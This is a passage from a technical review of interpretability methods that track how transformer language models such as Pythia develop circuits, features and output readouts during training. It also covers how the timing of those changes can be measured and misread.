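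The team followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured how much context helps a model by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. According to Kendiukhov's summary, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The benefit of context rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed at the same time.

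Many things change early in training, so two changes happening at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports switching off the induction heads in small models, which removed most of the benefit of context in those without MLP blocks. For large models, the paper presents evidence that induction heads account for most of this benefit, but describes that evidence as correlational.

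Repeating an ablation during training can also reveal a role that a component has lost by the end. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) blocked the direct path from first-layer heads to the output in a small transformer. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same heads had helped reduce the loss through that path.

Sometimes a mechanism develops long before behaviour changes. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It fitted its training examples early, but its accuracy on new ones rose much later and suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. The finished model did the addition with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. The researchers computed the loss throughout training, both with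 only those frequencies left in the output and with only those removed. Both measures changed gradually before accuracy on new examples jumped. But the frequencies came from the finished model, so the measures would miss an earlier mechanism that used different ones.

### Different heads, same algorithm

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included the name task and subject–verb agreement (with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet"). At each checkpoint they scored every connection by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

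The 80% rule has the same weakness as normalised recovery. When performance is close to zero, a few arbitrary connections may reach 80% of it. The team notes that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful.

Once the models began to learn the tasks, the heads emerged at similar times across model sizes. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. Timing also seems to vary little between seeds, at least for simple heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token in Pythia-14M emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed.

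But the heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, L4 H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. L5 H9 raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as L11 H0 was gaining it. Performance stayed steady throughout. Self-repair may contribute to this, but the team did not test it.

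To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and the final heads choose the output. The final heads are the name movers and the copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared. For each step, the team used path patching to compute

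$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected type of head}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could play that part}}$$

If ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.4 through the name movers, and ablating everything upstream of the name movers lowers it by 2.0, the S-inhibition heads' share of the effect is 70%. Shares calculated this way were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not change sharply when individual heads exchanged roles, which is good evidence that the replacement heads performed the same function.

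The result covers only one task and one model family. The team also started measuring only once every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so they would have missed a different algorithm earlier in training. A share of 50% also means that other components account for half of the effect.

Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B may be a counterexample. L13 H7 replaced two heads in layer 15, which is the last layer. The attention and MLP blocks of a Pythia layer receive the same input, so heads in layer 15 can affect only the final hidden state. L13 H7 can also act through the verb neurons in layers 14 and 15, so the change of head probably changed part of the path to the output too.

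Tigges and colleagues also compared whole circuits by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Larger models had more stable circuits by this measure, though the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" sometimes changed substantially late in training. The measure is sensitive to the cutoff for including a component. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10 and four components have these effects:

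| Component | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The circuit changes from A, B and C to A, B and D, so the overlap is only 50% (two of four connections), although no effect moved by more than 0.02. Sun avoids a cutoff by ranking all connections by their effects and computing the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0.8 in this example. Sun used this method to compare kinds of addition problem in the finished Gemma-2-2B, but it would also work for comparing checkpoints. But in a model with tens of thousands of connections, most effects may be close to zero, in which case their order is mostly noise.

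### Traces of models trained to write out their steps

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) used traces in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* to compare two ways of training 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as sorting several values or finding the largest. One version learned to answer directly, while the other learned to write out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

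The traces inserted one corrupted state at a time into a clean run and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. This drop was not divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap could not inflate it. In the models that answered directly, the states with large effects were mostly in layers 1 to 7. The models that wrote out their steps had no clearly critical states on comparison and sorting, but on a task that required two lookups in sequence, they had a clear chain of them in the middle and upper layers.

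The study uses only probes to follow the models through training. The traces compare trained models, so they suggest that the two kinds of training produce different mechanisms but not when those mechanisms diverged. The absence of critical states is also ambiguous, because a written list of values gives the model a second source for information in the question, and corrupting one copy may change nothing. The direct-answer sorting model got at most 18% of held-out lists right in the main results, so traces on those lists show little about how a model sorts.

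Partway through training, models in the study often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. Their steps and answers became consistent only later. Corrupting the model's internal states at the written steps, and repeating this at several checkpoints across that period, would show when the answer begins to depend on those steps.

### When a patch improves the score for another reason

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) patched 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, an open model trained mainly on European languages. They wanted to know when the model begins to represent a concept in a form that several languages share.

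One experiment averaged the model's states for the word "mill" across several translation prompts, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. It then inserted the average, from one layer onwards, into a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". If the model answers "moulin", the French for "mill", the average carries the concept, and the model can express it in a language that none of the averaged prompts used.

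The team used 256 pairs of nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, because "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token. Calculating accuracy doesn't involve dividing by a small number, so the measure stays usable at weak checkpoints. With 256 items, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points.

For most language pairs, patching roughly matched or beat ordinary translation of the same word across the checkpoints. States averaged over several languages did nearly as well as states from an English copying task, and sometimes better. Körner and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) conclude that shared concepts emerge early and that the model keeps refining them.

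"Early" is imprecise here because the checkpoints are far apart. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens and has 26 checkpoints, an average of one per 154 billion tokens. Pythia-1B learned agreement within about 4 billion tokens. A period in which EuroLLM kept its languages separate could have begun and ended between two checkpoints.

The team also read the outputs and found that some gains did not come from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without the patch and the expected "attorney" with it. Averaging over languages had removed the "avocado" meaning, because the other languages use separate words for the two. In another case, the model copied the French word "tour" unchanged, and the patch changed its answer to "tower".

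Such effects can distort a curve over training. At early checkpoints, the model tended to copy words instead of translating them. A large gain from patching at that stage may partly measure how well the patch discourages copying. The gain could shrink later because the model copies less, even if its shared concepts haven't changed. Reading a sample of outputs at several checkpoints is the best way to avoid this mistake.

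### Moving states from one checkpoint to another

A patch can also insert a state computed by one checkpoint into another, which continues from it. This tests whether the later layers of one checkpoint can use what the earlier layers of another produce. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried this on addition, using one checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning and one from the end of post-training. The patched state came from a problem with the opposite carried digit, so it should have changed the answer in a predictable way.

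Crossing checkpoints can disrupt the model even if the inserted state has the right content. The study therefore subtracts the result of a control patch from the same problem:

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

Here $m$ is the log-probability of the digit that the changed carry predicts minus that of the original digit. If the two patches give 0.5 and 0.3, only the difference of 0.2 is evidence of a carry signal. The experiment covered 15 pairs of problems and found no clear sign that later training had introduced a carry variable. The control would matter even more in pretraining, where representations can rotate sharply between checkpoints.

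### Intervening on training itself

All of these experiments patch or ablate a saved checkpoint, so they show what the model uses at that step, but not what was needed earlier in training to get there. The two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B might have been necessary for L13 H7 to take over later, or L13 H7 might have developed just as well without them. To find out, a researcher would have to train the model again while preventing those heads from carrying the subject's number.

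*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on BERT, a model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The paper calls this specialisation syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training, it appeared suddenly at the start of a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

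This order suggests that the ability depends on the structure, but there was reason for doubt, because seeds with more of the structure were not better at language. The team therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks on which the team tested the models after fine-tuning.

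| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure prevented the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy, and the team concludes that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The averages support a weaker claim, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' margin over chance (0.5 on BLiMP). The team acknowledges that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

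The penalty also restricts attention between related words whatever that attention is for, and it made the model worse in general. Penalising attention between randomly chosen pairs of words would show how much of this damage comes from restricting attention at all.

The last row of the table shows that briefly suppressing the structure made the model slightly better, although the advantage faded with longer training. Patching a checkpoint could not have shown this. The team's explanation is that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which appears at about step 6,000 when the structure is suppressed. If suppression continued well past that point, the structure no longer emerged suddenly as it usually does, even after the penalty ended.

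Other studies have intervened on training without a penalty. Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer's architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, and the jump in how much the model benefited from context moved with them. This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the original coincidence in timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer's training with 19 quantities, three of which together make an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still emerged, and slightly sooner, so changes in the other 16 were not needed, at least in that very simple model.

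Reordering the training data doesn't change the loss function or the architecture. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) began training with 1.2 billion tokens selected to help a particular circuit form, without changing the overall dataset. This order improved prediction on mathematics and code, but not on web text, compared with mixing the same data evenly. An advantage remained after 100 billion tokens. Data that helps one circuit form may also teach the model other things, so the gain alone doesn't show that the circuit caused it.

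## When the model's output layer lags behind its hidden states

Training changes the readout as well as the layers below it, so a model's outputs can improve even if its hidden states contain the same information. This makes most of the curves in the previous section harder to interpret, because accuracy, log-probability and the logit difference all depend on the readout. A method from He and colleagues separates the effect of changes in the readout from the effect of changes in the layers below it.

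### Two sources of a change in a logit

A token's logit is $h \cdot w_v$, the final hidden state times the token's readout row. If the state changes from $h$ to $h'$ and the row from $w_v$ to $w_v'$ between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

$$h' \cdot w_v' - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h \cdot (w_v' - w_v) + (h' - h) \cdot (w_v' - w_v)$$

The first term comes from the hidden state alone and the second from the readout alone. The third is zero unless both change. The formula also works for the difference between two logits, with $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ in place of $w_v$.

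Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" produces the final state (1, 2), where the second number encodes whether the subject is plural, and the readout difference $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is (−1, 0.25). The score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model prefers "is". Later the state is (1, 3), the readout difference is (−0.5, 1), and the score is 2.5. The change in the state alone accounts for 0.25 of the 3.0 rise, the change in the readout alone for 2.0, and the joint term for 0.75. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model learned to recognise plural subjects in this interval, although the earlier state already encoded the plural.

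The step-1,000 state of Pythia-1B that favours "is" under its own readout and "are" under the final one is a real example.

Causal traces have the same problem. Suppose "The key to the cabinet" produces the state (1, −2). Under the early readout, the two prompts score −0.5 and −1.5, a gap of 1.0. Under the later readout, the same two states score 1.5 and −2.5, a gap of 4.0. The raw effect of restoring the plural signal would quadruple without any change in the layers that carry it. Normalised recovery corrects for this only if the new readout scales every component's contribution by the same factor. Otherwise, one head can seem to take over from another because the readout has started to respond to the first head's direction. This is unlikely to explain the rise of L13 H7 by step 18,000, because Pythia's readout changes most before step 2,000. Changes in the readout also affect attribution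 patching, because its gradients start from an output score.

The logit lens, which applies the readout to states from earlier layers, is also biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, partly because hidden states drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens greatly reduces this bias by learning a correction for each layer. But its output still passes through the checkpoint's own readout, so the confound between checkpoints remains.

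### How to separate the hidden state from the readout

He and colleagues call information **available** if a linear probe can read it from the final hidden state, and **natively expressed** if the model's own readout prefers the right answer. Measuring both takes five steps:

1. At checkpoint $t$, save the final hidden state at the last token of each prompt, after the model's last normalisation. This is exactly what the readout receives.
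2. Train a probe to predict whether the subject is singular or plural, and test it on nouns that it has not seen. All prompts with "key" or "keys" therefore go into the same fold of the cross-validation.
3. Score "are" against "is" with the checkpoint's own readout.
4. Swap in the readout from another checkpoint $s$ and score the same state again:

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \big(w_{\text{are}}^{(s)} - w_{\text{is}}^{(s)}\big)$$

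5. Repeat the swap with every intermediate readout and record the highest accuracy. This is called a readout sweep. Because the researcher picks the winner after seeing the scores, the result is an upper bound on what any one of those readouts can do.

The probe needs several controls. A probe at step 0 shows what is readable before training. A probe on the words of the prompt tests whether the hidden state is needed. Probes on random numbers or shuffled labels test whether the classifier can fit anything it receives.

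### Subject number in Pythia before step 1,000

For the running example, He and colleagues used 320 prompts, made from 20 nouns in singular and plural and eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe's accuracy was near ceiling by step 512, while the model's own readout was at chance. The table shows accuracies from a simpler probe applied to a broader set of tasks. They chose the swapped readout that did best on half of the prompts and scored it on the other half.

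| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best swapped readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
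| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The probe gives good evidence that subject number is available early, because it works on new nouns and its accuracy starts near chance. How long the probe's lead over the model's output lasts is uncertain, because on the two agreement tasks in Pythia-6.9B, the model's own accuracy had already risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000. The probe had no clear lead for "herself" and "himself".

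On other tasks, the probe already scored high at step 0, with 0.92 on the name task and 0.86 to 0.89 on number comparisons. A large early gap on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that training had taught the model anything.

The readout is less clearly the cause of the gap on agreement. At step 512, even the best swapped readout was at chance, so none of the intermediate readouts could decode grammatical number. The hidden state may have encoded number along a direction that later readouts don't use, in which case the state had to change too.

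The comparison also favours the probe, which learns its cut-off from the labels, while the readout's cut-off is fixed at zero. In the two-number example, the early scores of −0.5 and −1.5 both favour "is", so accuracy is 50%, although a cut-off at −1 would separate the prompts and give 100%. Checking whether "are" scores higher after "keys" than after "key" would show how much of the gap comes from a general preference for "is".

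A late readout can't explain every gap. An output that ignored the subject would score 0.50 in the last row of the table, so the model's score of 0.22 means that its preferences depended on the prompt in the wrong way, perhaps because it followed the nearer noun. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on this type of sentence was only 0.75, compared with 1.00 for the probe.

### What readout swaps add

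Better evidence that the output layer lags comes from ordinary next-token prediction. He et al. took hidden states from early Pythia-1B checkpoints on Wikipedia text in nine languages and decoded them with output layers from later checkpoints. The step-1,000 output layer lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512.

These averages mostly reflect languages that were rare in Pythia's training data. English made up 2.3% of the predictions in the test but about 97% of the training corpus. For English, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. Applying the step-1,000 readout to step-256 states raised the English loss by 0.73 nats. From step 1,000 onwards, no swap clearly lowered the English loss.

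Swapping in the final readout raised the agreement accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 0.800 to 0.925. The swap relies on each coordinate having the same role at both checkpoints. To test this, the team rotated the final readout with a Procrustes alignment so that its rows matched the step-1,000 rows as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 0.566.

The gain therefore depends on the final readout's original orientation. The fall does not prove that the gain was accidental, because the rotation fits about 50,000 rows at once and can turn the difference between "are" and "is" away from the number direction. The aligned readout did worse than even the step-1,000 readout, which suggests that something like this happened. But a result that changes this much under a reasonable alignment is weak evidence that the readout was limiting agreement.

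The last normalisation causes a related difficulty because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the readout. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the readout leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the result of a swap with another checkpoint. Individual saved readouts can also be faulty. Decoding step-47,000 states of Pythia-1B gave a loss of 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. A sweep across checkpoints shows such an outlier, but someone who ran only a single swap could mistake it for a change in the model.

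### A crosscoder for the readout weights

To find out when the readout itself changes, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights instead of to activations. Each input is one token's readout row at all 32 checkpoints, and the design otherwise largely follows Ge and colleagues. The team first centred and rescaled the rows at each checkpoint so that growth in the average row would not dominate the result.

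This requires no text and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that a sample of text might miss. The latents are also easy to relate to outputs. If "are", "were" and "have" share a latent, a hidden state that points along the latent's decoder direction changes all three logits together, in proportion to the decoder norm.

The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and in OLMo-2-7B, with about 1–2% of latents active per row. In the three Pythia models, several kinds of change happened at once between steps 512 and 1,600. Pythia-1B learned agreement at about the same time, so both terms of the logit were changing when its accuracy rose.

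Another experiment, which does not rely on the crosscoder, shows what the rows learn. The team trained probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the readout rows of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 0.50 at step 0 to 0.87 at the end of training, and all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000. When the team kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the data, final median accuracy fell to 0.84 and 34 categories were readable.

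In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found similarly early organisation in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. Frequent words and function words reached their final vectors sooner than rarer ones. The rows for "is" and "are" should therefore settle relatively early, and a test with rarer verbs might show a longer lag.

The histories of single latents are less reliable. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, which had 24,576 latents, 24% of latents were strong early and then faded. That share rose to 41% when the dictionary had only 8,192 latents.

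The crosscoder can also show which parts of the readout separate "are" from "is". The team decoded step-1,000 states with a reconstruction of the final readout and used half of the prompts to choose the eight latents that contributed most. On the other half, removing those eight lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, while keeping only those eight raised it to 0.938. Removing eight comparable random latents instead gave 0.931.

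The same eight directions accounted for at most 1% of the hidden states' length, but removing them lowered accuracy under the step-1,000 readout from 0.781 to 0.500, so that readout already depended on some of them. The later change in the readout strengthened or redirected a signal that the model was already partly using.

### Changing how fast the readout learns

All these tests use saved checkpoints, so they can't show what would have happened with a faster readout. He and colleagues therefore trained small Pythia-style models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Three runs had the same starting weights and data order and differed only in the learning rate of the readout.

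To measure availability, the team divided tokens into four classes by frequency and trained a probe to predict the next token's class. They measured native expression as the model's own accuracy on the same classes.

| Readout learning rate | Median peak of readout latents | Gain from a later readout, step-256 states | Probe no longer ahead by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | Step 128 | 0.91 nats | Step 2,048 | 3.405 |
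| 1× | Step 64 | At most 0.05 nats | Step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | Step 32 | None | Step 1,024 | 3.369 |

A faster readout developed earlier, and the early gap between probe and output was smaller. In the slowest run, the gain from a later readout also remained after Procrustes alignment, unlike the gain on agreement in Pythia-1B. A fourth run, with half the usual warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), had the same median peak as the 1× run.

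This is the best evidence that the readout's speed affects when information reaches the output. It does not isolate the readout completely, because changing the readout also changes the gradients that train the layers below. The experiment also does not directly test agreement, since it measured only the frequency class of the next token.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each condition had only one training run, and fitting three dictionaries to each run shows only how much the results vary between dictionaries. Most checkpoints were at powers of two, so each shift in the median peak was one checkpoint. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

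At step 128, the 4× run's loss was 1.20 nats below the 1× run's, but by the end of training all four runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. Comparing the two recipes at step 128 would therefore have greatly overstated the difference in their final losses. The learning rate was still close to its peak when training stopped, so the final order could change once it decays.

The output layer's learning rate also varies in practice. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), for example, searches for a separate optimum for the output layer. Two models trained with different recipes could therefore express the same information in their outputs at different training steps, even if their hidden states developed at the same pace.

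### Information that is present but unused

A probe bypasses the readout, but it can't replace a measure of the model's output. At the last token, the final hidden state feeds only the readout. If the readout does not respond to subject number in that state, the model is not using that information to choose the verb, even if a probe can decode it accurately. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* notes that nobody has independently validated the assumption that probe performance tracks what a model learns during training.

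Comparisons between probes and outputs can also mislead if the two are scored differently. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models on eight tasks, such as addition and reversing digits. Just before a model reached 50% accuracy on a task, a probe could already read much of the answer from its hidden states. But the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored token by token. On two-digit addition, the smallest model scored 43% and the probe 75%. If errors are independent, 75% accuracy per digit gives 56% accuracy on two-digit answers and 42% on three-digit answers, so the difference in scoring could explain most of that gap.

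Removing information from a model tests more directly whether the model uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly read the nesting depth from the hidden states (a correlation of 0.67), but removing the probe's directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends, so calling them unused would be too strong.

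The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that patching some middle-layer states changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states.

A causal trace can bypass the output layer by using a probe at the last token as its score. At step 512 of Pythia-1B, a researcher could restore the clean state for "keys" in the run on "The key to the cabinet" and check whether the probe's reading at position 4 changes from singular to plural. If it does, the model already carries the subject's grammatical number to the position where it predicts the verb, even though its output does not yet depend on that information.

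## How to date a change in training

A claim such as "the model learned agreement at step 1,000" is an estimate, and the gaps between checkpoints limit its precision. The date also depends on the rule used to pick one point on a curve, and it can change with the dictionary, the prompts and the training run.

### The gap between checkpoints

Pythia's public checkpoints are at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. If a model fails a test at step 512 and passes it at step 1,000, the change happened in the 488 steps between them, which is about one billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step. No analysis of these checkpoints can date the change more precisely, so the date should be that interval and not a single step.

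The checkpoints used in published analyses are often further apart than the ones that were saved. Ge et al. and He et al. used the same 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, which skip from step 34,000 to step 47,000, a gap of 27 billion tokens.

Uneven gaps between measurements can also create a false peak. In three of the four small models that He and colleagues trained, the rotation of the readout's decoder directions seemed to peak late in training. But that rotation was measured over a gap of about 1,600 steps, while the gap before it was under 450. A direction that turns at a constant speed turns further in a longer gap, so each change has to be compared with the length of its gap.

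Narrowing an interval usually means training again and saving more checkpoints. This is practical for small models. Each of those runs trained a model with 31 million parameters and took about 21 hours on one A40 graphics processor.

### Four rules for the onset

Take an invented series of accuracies on a task where chance is 0.50:

| Step | 0 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
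|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Four common rules give these dates:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: the first checkpoint with at least 0.90 | Step 3,000 |
| Sustained rise: at least 0.05 above the value at step 0, three checkpoints in a row | Step 256 |
| Steepest change: the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints | Steps 1,000–2,000 |
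| Change point: the split that fits best if accuracy has one level before it and another after it | Steps 1,000–2,000 |

The first two dates differ by a factor of almost twelve, but both are correct because they mark different events. The fixed threshold marks when performance becomes reliable, and the sustained rise marks when the model first improves on its untrained state.

He and colleagues used a sustained rise to date when word categories become readable from the readout. Comparing with step 0 matters because some probes score well before training. Requiring the rise to last for three checkpoints in a row protects against noise. With 320 independent prompts, random guessing scores at least 0.55 about 4% of the time at any one checkpoint. The protection is weaker when every checkpoint is tested on the same prompts, since lucky guesses can persist from one to the next. The rule also becomes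 stricter later in training, when checkpoints are further apart. Three checkpoints starting at step 128 span 384 steps, while the last three in the 32-checkpoint schedule span 27,000.

A threshold can also be set relative to the curve. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures a word's surprisal, which is high when the model gives the word a low probability. It fits an S-shaped curve to the surprisal over training and dates the word to the point halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model reaches. This follows research on children, which dates a word to the age when half of them say it.

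In the invented series, the halfway point is 0.73. A straight line between the neighbouring checkpoints reaches it at step 1,318, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis reaches it at step 1,247. The data give no reason to prefer either date. The halfway point also depends on when training stops, because further improvement moves it and makes the date later.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) fits a more flexible curve and dates the change to where the curve first crosses the halfway point. It also reports that surprisal rises again over the long term for some examples. For those examples, the first crossing dates a gain that the model later loses, so anyone reporting a date should also state whether the change lasted.

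When the steepest change occurs depends on whether gains are measured per checkpoint or per step. Accuracy rises most per checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but most per step between steps 128 and 256. He et al. measured gains per checkpoint and found that 33 of 35 word categories in Pythia-160M had their largest gain in one of the three gaps between checkpoints from step 128 to step 1,000. They compare this with the 10% expected if the largest gain fell in a random gap. That baseline is too low, because several of the other gaps cover only a few steps, in which little can change.

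A change-point fit always returns a date, even when the data follow a straight line, so it is worth checking that a curve with a break fits clearly better than one without.

### Scores and axes that make growth look sudden

A score that counts only fully correct answers can jump even when the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily. Suppose an answer needs ten correct tokens, errors are independent, and accuracy on each token rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The share of fully correct answers is then 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100%.

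The agreement results contain a milder case. Pythia-1B rose from 50% at step 512 to 80% at step 1,000 when He and colleagues scored each prompt separately. Yao and colleagues' stricter score, which counts a pair only if both verbs are right, starts near zero. On the same prompts, a model with 80% of single answers right would have between 60% and 80% of pairs right, so the pair score can rise by 60 points or more while the single score rises by 30. Even the single score records only whether the model scores "are" above "is" on each prompt. A plot of the average logit difference also shows growth before and after the point where that order switches.

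The choice of axis also affects how sudden a change looks. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the step takes up the same width. If a quantity grows at a constant rate from step 0 to step 143,000, half of its growth falls in the last doubling. That doubling takes up about a seventeenth of an axis that starts at step 1, so the steady growth looks like a late jump. A linear axis can make early changes look sudden. Growth between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up only 0.7% of its width, although the model trained on two billion tokens in that time.

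### Gradual formation and a common starting point

Xu and colleagues followed features with a chain of SAEs and concluded that most features form gradually. Ge and colleagues used one crosscoder for all checkpoints and found that most new features begin to form around step 1,000. These results are compatible because the first is about how long formation takes and the second is about when it starts. If 100 features all began to form at step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times up to step 100,000, both descriptions would be correct.

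Ge and colleagues also found that the time from a feature's first appearance to its peak varied considerably, with some features developing gradually and others abruptly. This supports the idea that features start to appear in the same period, but not that they all develop abruptly at the same time.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the methods. Xu and colleagues average the similarity of 300 pairs formed from 25 examples. If the examples joined a cluster one at a time, this average would rise smoothly even if each one joined abruptly. The share of similar pairs would be 3% with 5 examples in the cluster, 26% with 13, and 63% with 20. The first 1,000 steps also take up more than half the width of Xu and colleagues' logarithmic axis, which makes early changes look slow.

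The crosscoder can err in the opposite direction, because its penalty hides features while they are weak and makes them seem to start later and more abruptly than they did. Its checkpoints near the turning point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so features that began hundreds of steps apart can seem to begin together. The studies also used different models and layers, so both measures would need to be applied to the same features to show how much of the contrast is real.

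### Testing whether several changes coincide

A cluster of changes near one step could be an accident, especially if the researcher looks at many curves. He and colleagues used a circular-shift test to check whether six kinds of change in the readout coincided more than chance would predict. They included changes in decoder norms, rotation of decoder directions and turnover among the strongest features. The test has four steps:

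1. Compute each measure for every pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
2. Add up each measure within a window of training, rescale the six totals, and take their geometric mean. One total near zero pulls the mean down to near zero, so a high score requires all six to be high together.
3. Shift each measure's series in time by its own random amount, moving values that fall off the end back to the start. Every series keeps its shape, but the alignment between them is lost.
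4. Recompute the score for 200 such shifts. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the real data, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + 200}$$

In a small example without rescaling, two measures both have the values 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1. Their geometric mean peaks at √(9 × 9) = 9. After any of the five shifts of one series against the other, the highest value is √(9 × 1) = 3. No shift matches the real peak, so $p$ = 1/6, the smallest value that five shifts allow.

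He and colleagues also resampled the dictionary's features 400 times and recorded which window came out on top.

| Model | Selected window (steps) | $p$ | Resamples with the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
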